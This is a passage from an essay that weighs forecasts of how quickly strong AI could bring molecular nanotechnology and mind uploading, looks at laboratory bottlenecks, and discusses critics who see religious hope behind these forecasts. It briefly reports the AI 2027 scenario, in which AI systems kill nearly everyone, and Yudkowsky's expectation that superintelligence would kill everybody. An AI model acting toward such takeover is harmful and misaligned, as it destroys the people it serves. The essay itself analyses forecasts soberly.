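The biology is good evidence that molecular machines are possible and that evolution has missed many useful designs. It gives very little idea of how long the testing would take, and the lag depends mostly on that.

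The conclusion has reached more people than the reasoning behind it. The futurist Michael Anissimov told readers of the magazine GOOD that smarter-than-human intelligence might be the most direct route to nanofactories. *Untergangsszenarien* (2026), a German news agency report published in Rhein-Zeitung that September, relayed Yudkowsky's warning that a superior intelligence could design tiny artificial organisms that multiply using simple raw materials, but it gave no estimate of how long this would take.

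### From a week to more than a decade

Other recent forecasts allow more time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. The number of human researchers grows by about 4 per cent a year, while the research that AI systems could do was growing at least 25-fold a year. Researchers make the easy discoveries first, and people who work on the same problem at the same time often duplicate one another's work. After allowing for both kinds of diminishing returns, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that total research effort would have to grow about 600-fold over ten years to produce a century of progress.

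To be cautious, they round this up to 1,000 and multiply by ten to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. Even in their conservative scenario, research effort grows ten-million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers. They therefore think that a century's worth of progress or far more in a decade is "more likely than not".

They list atomically precise manufacturing among the technologies such an explosion could bring, but don't give it a date. Their century of progress is an average over all fields. They expect mathematics and computer science to speed up most, and fields that need slow or expensive experiments to speed up least. Slow fields do not prevent rapid progress overall, as they point out, but an assembler depends on particular fields. If software research went thirty times faster and experimental chemistry only three times faster, an assembler that needed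 60 years of chemistry at the current pace would still take 20 years.

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster quoted by Epoch AI, expects a much shorter lag. She thinks a vast population of superhuman AI agents would probably develop something like molecular nanotechnology "a year or two into this process". Epoch AI divide this kind of argument into two claims: AI will become far better than human experts soon after it automates AI research, and enough such AI could then build almost anything within a couple of years. They find the first claim quite plausible. For the second, they suggest first asking whether a billion AIs only as good as the top human experts could build an assembler within a few years. If they could, smarter ones surely could too, and answering the question doesn't require guessing how a superintelligence thinks.

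*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, has superintelligence arriving around the end of 2027. In one of its two endings, AI systems kill nearly everyone in 2030, and robots scan the victims' brains and store the copies. This puts at least the first half of uploading two to three years after superintelligence, but the scanning is a detail in a story, and the scenario doesn't explain how the scanners work. In November 2025 Kokotajlo said he now expected the AI milestones around 2030, which moves the starting date but adds no information about how long after superintelligence uploading would arrive.

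Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, discussed uploading directly in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagined millions of copies of an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, and asked what the "marginal returns to intelligence" would be. The phrase adapts an idea from economics. A farmer with plenty of workers but very little land gains almost nothing by hiring another worker, and a laboratory with plenty of intelligence may gain almost nothing from more of it. Amodei listed things that might then be scarce, including good data and the time cells and machines need to do their work. He still expected AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten.

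Amodei thought uploading was almost certainly possible in principle, but he expected technical and social obstacles to delay it beyond that period even with powerful AI. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he still described uploads only as something that might someday help people escape their physical limits.

| Forecast | Starting point | What follows | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
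| Yudkowsky, 2008 | A mind a million times faster than a person | Molecular nanotechnology | About a week, "imaginably" |
| Cotra | A vast population of superhuman AI agents | Molecular nanotechnology or similar | A year or two |
| *AI 2027* | Superintelligence | Scanned and stored human brains | Two to three years |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | AI that matches human researchers | A century of average progress | Less than ten years |
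| Amodei | AI smarter than Nobel Prize winners | Uploading | Probably more than five to ten years |

These forecasts differ partly because they start from different kinds of AI. Most of the remaining difference comes from how much the forecasters think research would be delayed by physical processes, a limit Max More had raised as an objection in 1998.

### What unlimited thinking leaves over

Suppose people would need 20 years to develop an assembler, and 20 per cent of that time is laboratory work that no amount of thinking can avoid. AI that did all the thinking instantly would still need four years. If laboratory work took half the time, it would need ten.

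To get below that, somebody has to speed up the laboratory work as well:

| Laboratory share of a 20-year project | Laboratory work at its present speed | Four times faster | Ten times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 years | 1 year | About 5 months |
| 50% | 10 years | 2.5 years | 1 year |
| 80% | 16 years | 4 years | About 19 months |

Twenty years may also be too optimistic a starting point. If Snodin's guess is roughly right, people working without advanced AI would probably need much longer. If a project would take them 60 years and half of that was laboratory work, AI would still need 30 years at the present laboratory speed, or three years if laboratory work went ten times faster.

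Economists have a more general way of describing the problem. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* applies it to AI research, where the scarce input is computing power for experiments, but it works equally well for laboratories. Call the amount of laboratory work K and the amount of thinking L, and set both to 1 at today's level. The rate of progress Y is then

Y = [aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

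where a is the weight of laboratory work and ρ measures how easily thinking can replace it. If ρ is below zero, progress has a ceiling however much thinking there is. The calculation for the 20-year project is the special case in which ρ is −1. With a at 0.5, the ceiling is twice today's rate, which turns 20 years into ten.

If thinking can replace experiments a little more easily, the ceiling is much higher. With a still at 0.5 and ρ at −0.2, it is 32 times today's rate, and the 20-year project could take as little as seven and a half months. Nobody has measured ρ for research on molecular machines, so even if experiments limit progress, the lag could be ten years or less than one.

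### Ways to shorten the laboratory work

Yudkowsky and Soares accept the basic point in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, another part of their supplement. They compare research to a shopping trip, where a faster ride doesn't shorten the time spent in the shop. But they argue that a very intelligent shopper would find ways to spend less time there. A fast mind could get more out of old data, replace slow tests with quick ones, run many tests at once, or build better instruments.

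Physicists have known the laws relevant to molecular machines since the 1920s, but the equations are extremely hard to solve for more than a few atoms. This differs from the problem Einstein faced, where the missing piece was a theory. General relativity explained a known oddity in Mercury's orbit, and Yudkowsky and Soares argue that careful thinkers could tell it was right before anyone tested it on new data. In an online discussion, *For FAI*, someone who designs arrangements of atoms for a living found it hard to believe that people lack assemblers only because they aren't clever enough, and pointed to how quickly these calculations get harder as atoms are added.

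The computation needed by one of the most trusted methods for simulating molecules grows roughly as the seventh power of the molecule's size, so simulating ten times as many atoms takes about ten million times as much computation. If computing power per dollar doubles every 16 months, it would take about 31 years to grow that much.

AI has helped a lot here. Researchers train neural networks on accurate calculations for small groups of atoms, and the networks then predict the forces in much larger groups with a tiny fraction of the computation. A superintelligence would presumably find better shortcuts. But a network trained on calculations tends to reproduce their errors, and even small errors matter in mechanosynthesis, as CBN Nano found when the wrong bond kept breaking.

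In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported an experiment in which GPT-5 ran an automated laboratory to find a cheaper mixture for making proteins without living cells. The model designed about 36,000 mixtures, robots tested them, and the cost of the protein fell by 40 per cent. The search took only six rounds because each round tested thousands of mixtures at once.

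Parallel work is much less useful when each experiment depends on the result of the last, because the number of rounds then matters more than the number of experiments. As an invented example, suppose that developing an assembler takes 200 rounds, and that chemists need two weeks in each round to make and test a new molecular tool. One laboratory would need nearly eight years. A thousand laboratories could try a thousand tools in every round, which might cut the number of rounds to 50 and the time to less than two years. A million laboratories would probably not cut the time by another large factor, because nobody can test an improvement to an assembler's arm before building the arm.

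Strong AI would also need laboratories. In *What if he just said "Some sort of super-powerful nanofactory-like thing?"*, another online discussion, a commenter doubted that even a million superintelligences could invent nanotechnology in a year. The commenter argued that computing power on Earth is limited, as is everything else the experiments would need.

In 2024 chemists at the National University of Singapore described a scanning probe microscope that uses neural networks, trained partly on chemists' judgements, to carry out reactions at chosen places in a single molecule. This is close to what someone would need to build assemblers. An AI operator can work through the night and learn from thousands of attempts, but it still has to wait for the microscope to scan the surface and for somebody to cool the apparatus and supply new molecules.

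Yudkowsky and Soares give the Human Genome Project as an example of people finding and removing bottlenecks. It was supposed to take 15 years but took 13, and researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two with better methods and equipment. So good instruments can make laboratory work many times faster. But that fast phase followed 11 years of preparation, which strong AI would have to shorten too.

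Engineers get some difficult things right with little trial and error. Yudkowsky and Soares mention space probes, which are so expensive to change after launch that their designers think everything through in advance. But those designers can test the whole probe for vibration and cold before launch, and they use metals and electronics that other people have tested for decades, whereas designers of the first assembler would have no tested parts.

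So a superintelligence could probably make the laboratory work several times faster, and perhaps more than ten times faster. That makes a lag of a few years quite possible. A lag of only a week would require nearly every experiment to work the first time, in a field where the best calculations still get simple reactions wrong. A lag of 20 years is also possible, particularly if the job is much harder than Drexler's supporters think.

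### Six years after protein folding

The week in Yudkowsky's 2008 scenario began with a fast mind solving the protein folding problem, meaning it could design proteins to do particular jobs. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved an important part of this problem, predicting a protein's shape from its sequence. It has since predicted more than 200 million structures. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that this would in some ways have taken millions of researcher-years in the laboratory. Protein design has also improved greatly. In 2023 David Baker's group at the University of Washington reported that 19 per cent of the proteins it designed to stick to chosen targets did so when tested, a far higher rate than earlier methods achieved.

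Nobody has used these tools to build an assembler, which shows that design can advance hugely without the remaining steps following soon afterwards. This does not refute Yudkowsky, because his scenario needed a mind that could plan those steps, and AlphaFold does one job and cannot plan. A result of 19 per cent is very good for a biologist, who can pick out the designs that work, but a machine with many designed parts needs all of them to work together.

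AlphaFold also owed much of its success to the roughly 170,000 protein structures DeepMind trained it on, which researchers had worked out by experiment over some fifty years. This supports Yudkowsky and Soares in one way, because the data contained far more than anyone had managed to extract from them. But mechanosynthesis has no such collection. CBN Nano's main paper on placing carbon reports 351 attempts with one kind of tool. To learn mechanosynthesis the way AlphaFold learned proteins, an AI would first have to do a very large number of experiments.

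AI's achievements in 2026 suggest the same thing. The most impressive results were in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check an answer almost at once, so a system can learn from an enormous number of attempts. AI has also helped experimental science, but it usually depends on data or instruments that people have already produced. It played almost no part in the mechanosynthesis experiments, so nobody yet knows how much a determined effort to apply it there would achieve.

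### Help that comes after the first assembler

Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 4*, an essay that guessed nanotechnology would come by "2030 or even 2040", claims that strong AI might have less effect on when the first assembler arrives than on what happens afterwards. Even with working nanomachines in the laboratory, engineers would have to design products with huge numbers of moving parts. The essay's example is Drexler's idea for a spacesuit made of molecular machines, which would take immense engineering work to make safe. AI engineers could shorten that stage a great deal.

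This is Drexler's original reason for wanting AI, and it is the part of the work that suits AI best. Designers can do much of it on a computer, and Drexler is already trying to get them started. According to Bayesian Investor's *Drexler's Nanotech Software* (2024), he launched a free program for designing atomically precise machines in autumn 2024, written by people who have made video games. None of this shortens the wait for the first assembler, but if strong AI already exists when somebody builds one, the effects on the world could follow much sooner than they would in an ordinary industry.

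### If the design idea is wrong

Richard Jones has a different reason for doubting that AI will bring molecular nanotechnology quickly, which is that Drexler may have taken the wrong lessons from biology. If he did, Jones writes in his essay on Soft Machines, "it's not clear that AI will help". Jones observes that people in Silicon Valley expect artificial general intelligence to solve everything, including molecular nanotechnology, and he thinks that might be plausible if politics alone had held the field back.

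AI cannot make an unworkable design work. Umbrello and Baum warn in *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology* (2018) that atomically precise manufacturing may not be feasible. If rigid molecular machines turn out to work only at low temperatures, or only for a few reactions, a superintelligence will face the same limits as anyone else.

However, a strong AI might discover those limits much sooner and try something else. If it agreed with Jones about soft machines, it could develop those instead, and Yudkowsky's own outline starts with proteins rather than diamond. The result might transform medicine but never become a factory that makes almost anything out of almost any material, which is what "nanotechnology" usually means in forecasts of a single transforming event. Jones's argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that AI would deliver Drexler's machines, but a weaker reason to doubt that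 it would deliver some kind of powerful molecular technology.

Yudkowsky and Soares are confident that proteins could make the first hard tools, but Jones could not see how they would. No experiment has settled the question, and one that could may be the most useful to try.

### Uploading under strong AI

Strong AI could bring about uploading without an assembler. Now that AI has made tracing neurons much cheaper, the main physical task would be building enough electron microscopes. Photographing a human brain in about four years would take some 48,000 of them, compared with 20 for a mouse brain.

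Getting from 20 microscopes to 48,000 takes a little over 11 doublings. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that once AI and robots can replace almost all skilled workers, industrial output could double every few years or even every few months. Building the microscopes would take about 11 years if their number doubled every year, and less than three years if it doubled every three months. Adding four years for the imaging gives a total of 7 to 15 years. An AI could shorten this by inventing a faster microscope or by starting to scan before all the machines were ready.

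Researchers would also have to find out what the simulation needs to include, and much of this depends on experiments with living animals. An AI can analyse a recording of a fish's brain in seconds, but it cannot make the fish learn faster. These experiments could use thousands of animals at a time and run while the factories were building the microscopes. If wiring and cell types are enough, uploading might follow strong AI within about a decade. If Jones is right that the molecules matter, the microscopes would be the wrong instrument, and the wait could be much longer.

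Amodei's forecast that uploading would take more than five to ten years therefore seems reasonable. For it to arrive in two or three years, as in *AI 2027*, construction would have to be extremely fast and brain simulation would have to turn out to require little detail. People might also decide against uploading. A scan that destroys the brain needs a willing patient or a very recent corpse, and a government could forbid it.

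### A loop between AI and manufacturing

The arguments so far consider only how AI could help the other technologies. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing*, Shvydun, Bristot and Sato (2024) also consider how manufacturing could help AI. AI can interpret measurements, run simulations and design new systems for building things atom by atom. Better manufacturing can supply smaller and more efficient transistors, which let people run more AI. If the two technologies developed at about the same time, each could accelerate the other in a feedback loop. Shvydun and colleagues think this is likely and important enough to deserve its own analysis, which they leave to others.

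Their evidence is mostly about methods less ambitious than an assembler. They use "atomically precise manufacturing" to cover DNA folding, graphene ribbons a few atoms wide, and chip-making processes that add very thin films. AI and methods like these could plausibly improve each other, but this could go on for decades without anybody building a machine that copies itself.

The time needed to build factories would limit how much the loop could speed up. Suppose one turn takes four years, with three years of research and one year to build and equip a factory. Suppose also that each turn doubles the speed of the research. The next turn takes two and a half years, the one after that takes one and three-quarters, and later turns approach one year. The loop therefore levels off at four times its original speed.

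An assembler would remove that limit if it could build the next factory in days. This is why Yudkowsky's fast mind would have strong reason to build one, and why Drexler expected AI and assemblers to advance rapidly once combined. But the explosive part of this feedback loop can't begin until somebody has a working assembler. Until then, better AI depends on chips from ordinary factories, which usually take years to build.

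## The charge that shared hopes hold the package together

Forecasts that strong AI will quickly lead to assemblers and uploads depend on things nobody has measured, such as how much laboratory work it would take to develop an assembler. Some critics think people believe these forecasts mainly because they want them to be true. The technologies are supposed to bring great wisdom, endless life and plenty for everyone, which people have long looked for in religion.

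### Three divine attributes

Dale Carrico, a rhetorician at the University of California, Berkeley, has pressed this charge for years. Jews, Christians and Muslims traditionally describe God as all-knowing, all-powerful and perfectly good. Carrico (2013), in *Futurological Discourses and Posthuman Terrains*, argued that transhumanists have kept these attributes but now look for them in technology:

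| Attribute of God | Technological version | Carrico's examples |
|---|---|---|
| All-knowing | Superintelligence | The Singularity, "Friendly AI" |
| All-powerful | "Supercapacitation", often including a nearly endless life | Enhancement, immortalism, uploading |
| Perfectly good | Superabundance | Energy too cheap to meter, plastic, digitisation, nanotechnology |

AI fits its row well, but uploading fits less well because it is only one of several ways people hope to escape death. In a 2007 essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), Carrico called the second hope "superlongevity" and listed uploading alongside genetic and prosthetic medicine. Somebody who wants to live for ever could hope to do so through medicine alone and have no interest in being copied.

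Nanotechnology fits least well. A factory that can make almost anything seems powerful rather than good, and whether everyone got enough would depend on who owned it. Carrico argues that believers expect abundance to end political arguments about who gets what. But Drexler also hoped that molecular machines would repair people's cells, so nanotechnology belongs under long life as much as under abundance.

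People can also hold such hopes without relying on molecular nanotechnology or mind uploading. In *SUPERINTELLIGENCE, SUPERLONGEVITY, and SUPERHAPPINESS*, a July 2026 manifesto, the transhumanist philosopher David Pearce replaces abundance with happiness. He looks to gene editing, brain implants and AI, and mentions neither assemblers nor uploading. So Carrico's three hopes may explain why people like the package, but not why it contains these particular technologies.

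### Fear of death

Richard Jones had spent years criticising nanotechnology and uploading on technical grounds, and worried that he had persuaded few people. In *Does transhumanism matter?* he took up Carrico's explanation, describing transhumanism as a "belief package" that promises eternal life, abundance through nanotechnology and wisdom through AI. Carrico welcomed this in *Richard Jones on My Critique of Transhumanist/Singularitarian Futurisms* (2015). He thought much of the package's appeal had never come from its technical claims, so refuting them would not be enough to end that appeal.

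Jones's essay collection *Against Transhumanism* (2016) traces transhumanist hopes back to British Marxists of the early twentieth century and to the Russian Cosmists, including Nikolai Fyodorov, who wanted science to resurrect the dead. Fyodorov died in 1903, before anyone had proposed a molecular assembler or built an electronic computer, so at least some of the hopes are older than the technologies.

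The Italian transhumanist Giulio Prisco (2016), in *Review of ‘Against Transhumanism’ by Richard Jones*, quotes the passage in which Jones names a motive, the fear of "oblivion and the void". Jones concludes that nobody now alive will be uploaded, and asks what comfort this leaves for people who have that fear but don't want the traditional consolations of religion and philosophy.

Jones returned to the subject in *The enduring appeal of superintelligence, superabundance, and eternal life*, his review of *More Everything Forever* (2025) by the astrophysicist and writer Adam Becker. Becker describes an "ideology of technological salvation" among the leaders of Silicon Valley, who believe that every human problem is a technical one, that solving it will be very profitable, and that technology will free people from limits such as ageing and death. He too sees fear of death behind this ideology.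 He quotes Kurzweil, who will turn 81 in 2029, as saying that anyone who lives to that year will have the chance to live another 500 years.

Fear of death could make people believe in a link between two technologies as well as in each one separately. Someone who wants to be uploaded, but cannot see how anyone would scan a living brain, has a motive to believe in nanobots. Jones calls nanotechnology the *deus ex machina* of transhumanism. The same person also has a motive to expect short lags between the technologies, because uploading is no use to them if it becomes possible only after they die.

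### When "if" becomes "then"

The German philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, criticised a way of reasoning that makes distant technologies seem close. A writer begins with a condition, such as "if molecular manufacturing is achievable within 20 to 50 years", and concludes that people must prepare now for an age of global abundance. By the end of the sentence, the writer treats the condition as already met. Nordmann called this "foreshortening the conditional". He also complained that writers on nanotechnology confuse what the laws of nature allow with what people can build.

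A writer who forecasts several technologies can make this mistake more than once. Perhaps people could make nanobots if AI designed assemblers, and could scan brains if they had nanobots. A writer who drops each "if" ends up predicting uploads after showing only that they would follow from something else. In his 1998 message to the Extropians, Bostrom avoided the worst of this by stating his condition, that somebody builds an assembler, though a reader who remembers only the last step still loses that condition.

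One of Nordmann's examples came from a workshop on brain implants. In 2002 paralysed patients could spell out words on a screen at 2 bits per minute, and by 2006 they had reached 40 bits, or about five letters. According to the workshop's minutes, patients might communicate at the speed of speech by 2020 if progress continued at this rate. Nordmann rightly saw that two figures are not enough to establish a law. But in 2023 two American teams reported implants that let paralysed people produce 62 and 78 words per minute, about half the speed of ordinary conversation. The forecast was too optimistic, but it came much closer than such weak evidence gave reason to expect.

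Nordmann was less fair to Bostrom, who had written that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI rests on a big assumption that could turn out false, so people should consider the alternative. Nordmann objected that being unable to rule something out is not enough reason to take it seriously. Within twenty years AI had come close to human level, so Bostrom's advice was good. It can also make sense to prepare for something unlikely if the stakes are high, as people do when they insure a house against fire, though preparing for it is no reason to expect it.

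### What sympathisers noticed in 1998

Believers noticed the religious appeal long before Jones and Becker wrote about it. In Hanson's 1998 discussion of Vinge's Singularity, Max More wrote that the idea combined technological excitement with "the essence of Christian apocalyptic and millenarian hopes". He thought this attraction was why people should examine the idea critically, and he predicted his slower Surge instead.

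The science fiction writer David Brin placed the Singularity in a long tradition that he called "techno-transcendentalism". Earlier enthusiasts had expected salvation from Marxism, Freud's psychology, eugenics, nuclear power or space colonies. Brin observed that people with such hopes often feel contempt for the society around them. He then said that he too considered a singularity very likely, because "the alternative is simply too awful to accept". He argued that weapons of mass destruction were spreading so fast that civilisation would not survive without a rapid growth in wisdom. This danger is an excellent reason to want a singularity, but it doesn't make one more likely.

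Other contributors reported that Anders Sandberg thought the version of the idea most dangerous to discussion was the one in which people become something wholly different. He worried that it was so overwhelming that people would say nobody can predict anything beyond that point and stop thinking, much as a believer might say "It is the will of God".

### Checking the charge against the texts

Wanting something to be true does not make it false. A patient who badly wants a new drug to work may be right that it will. Carrico's 2013 essay shows how misleading it can be to judge a prediction by its believers' motives. The essay mocked the idea that cheaper computing would soon lead to superintelligent AI, and compared it to expecting a superintelligence from a growing pile of abacuses. Cheaper computing then helped bring AI close to human level in little more than a decade, whatever enthusiasts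 had hoped to gain from it.

If the charge is right and hope rather than engineering holds the technologies together, we would expect writers to assert the links with little engineering argument, as some do. Bostrom covered the step from superintelligence to nanotechnology in one sentence. Pearce admits that he has no detailed plan for ending ageing, then adds that "AI is a game-changer". But Drexler and Eth argued for their links in technical detail, and whatever they hoped for, a reader with no interest in living for ever can check their reasons.

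The charge is more plausible about the lags between technologies than about the links between them. Many writers explain how one technology would help another, but few explain why the help would come quickly. Bostrom's September message gave no time between the first assembler and the first upload. Kurzweil put back his date for nanotechnology but hardly changed the later dates that depend on it. One would expect this from a man who wants to live to see those later developments, but one would also expect it if lags are much harder to estimate than links, so the evidence is only suggestive.

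Yudkowsky is a difficult case for the critics. He gave the shortest lag of all for nanotechnology, but he expects superintelligence to kill everybody, so a wish for eternal life can't explain his forecast. Carrico does allow for dread. In his account, believers expect either a friendly or an unfriendly AI god, and nanobots that either bring abundance or reduce the world to goo. But if both hope and terror count as evidence for the charge, almost any forecast of dramatic change will confirm it.

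Spending offers another way to test the charge. Jones writes that people in Silicon Valley are allocating resources on a huge scale because of these beliefs. If so, one might expect them to have spent a good deal on assemblers and brain scanning. But AI gets vastly more money than brain emulation, and backers in Canada funded the most advanced work on mechanosynthesis. The ordinary pursuit of profit explains this pattern better than a desire for all three technologies does. A believer could reply that it makes sense to fund only AI if AI will produce the other two.

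### Why a detailed story can seem likelier than its parts

Even people with no strong hopes can find the whole package more convincing than they should. According to the conjunction rule, the probability that two things both happen can never be higher than the probability that one of them does:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

A and B together can't be more likely than A alone, because every future in which both happen is also one in which A happens. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) showed that people often break this rule, because a longer description can fit their idea of how things go better than a shorter one.

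One of their experiments, which Yudkowsky retells in his essay *Conjunction Fallacy*, tested 115 professional analysts at a forecasting congress in July 1982. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that this would happen and that the Soviet Union would also invade Poland. Both groups gave low figures, but the second group's average was more than three times as high. The invasion gave the analysts a cause for the break in relations, which made it easier to imagine.

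No analyst saw both statements, so none contradicted himself. The mention of Poland may also have reminded the second group of a real danger that the first had overlooked. But in that case the first group's estimate was too low, because the chance of a break in relations includes every way it could happen.

The usual story of the three technologies has the same structure. AI designs assemblers, assemblers build nanobots and nanobots scan brains, so each event causes the next. A reader may find this story easier to believe than the bare claim that people will be uploading their minds by 2045, even though the story requires more to go right. Nobody seems to have run the experiment with these technologies, though it would be easy.

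Suppose a forecaster gives strong AI a 90 per cent chance of arriving by 2045, assemblers 20 per cent and uploading 10 per cent. If the three are independent, the chance of getting all of them by then is 1.8 per cent. If uploading cannot happen without the other two, the chance rises to 10 per cent, the most these estimates allow. Requiring the three to arrive within a few years of one another can only lower the chance. Learning that AI would speed up work on assemblers is a good reason to raise the 20 per cent, but the forecaster then has to defend the new number.

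Yudkowsky himself used this research to criticise other futurists. In *Burdensome Details* he imagines one predicting an arms race with China, and asks where that specific detail came from. His own nanotechnology scenario is also detailed, but he presented it as one of many possible routes, and it is more likely that some route will work than that this particular one will.

### How transhumanists answered

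Michael Anissimov accepted Carrico's list. Fight Aging!'s *Superlongevity, Superintelligence, Superabundance* reproduces part of a 2009 post in which he called the three aims "a perfect summary of what we want and need". He thought they were extremely hard to achieve but "seemingly inevitable" if civilisation kept progressing, though not guaranteed in his lifetime.

Anissimov gave each aim its own route. Researchers would achieve long life by countering the damage of ageing at the molecular level, and abundance by building programmable machines that copy themselves. In that passage he didn't say any of the three would help bring about another, and he didn't mention uploading. This supports part of the charge, because he clearly saw the aims as belonging together without any technical link. But he didn't predict that they would all arrive at once.

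Prisco thought that nanotechnology and uploading were possible and that "our grandchildren, or theirs" would probably achieve them, but he found Jones's predictions more plausible than Kurzweil's. He coped with death in an openly religious way, by hoping that people in the far future would have the science to resurrect the dead.

Years earlier, in an essay that Carrico quoted at length on the IEET site, Prisco had forecast uploading by the end of this century or in the next. That was too late for him, so he had signed up to have his body frozen. Fear of death therefore doesn't have to lead to early forecasts, because someone who expects to be frozen can wait for uploading.

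Prisco rejected the accusation that transhumanists think technology develops by itself along a fixed path. He had already called it a straw man in *The Marxist and Christian Roots of Transhumanism* (2015).

In 2016 he put it more positively: "We don't make predictions, but plans." Plans aren't open to the criticism that Kurzweil's dates attract, but people can plan to build three technologies without any reason to think they will finish them together.

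Defenders can also reply that a group may form around several technologies because those technologies really are linked. Members of the British Interplanetary Society, founded in 1933, took an interest in rockets, navigation and spacesuits because a trip to the Moon would need all of them.

The Extropians partly fit this description. Drexler's book and their own FAQ gave them technical reasons to connect the three technologies. But they were also keen on smart drugs and libertarian politics, which aren't necessary for building an assembler or scanning a brain. A shared wish to escape human limits explains this wider set of interests better than engineering does.
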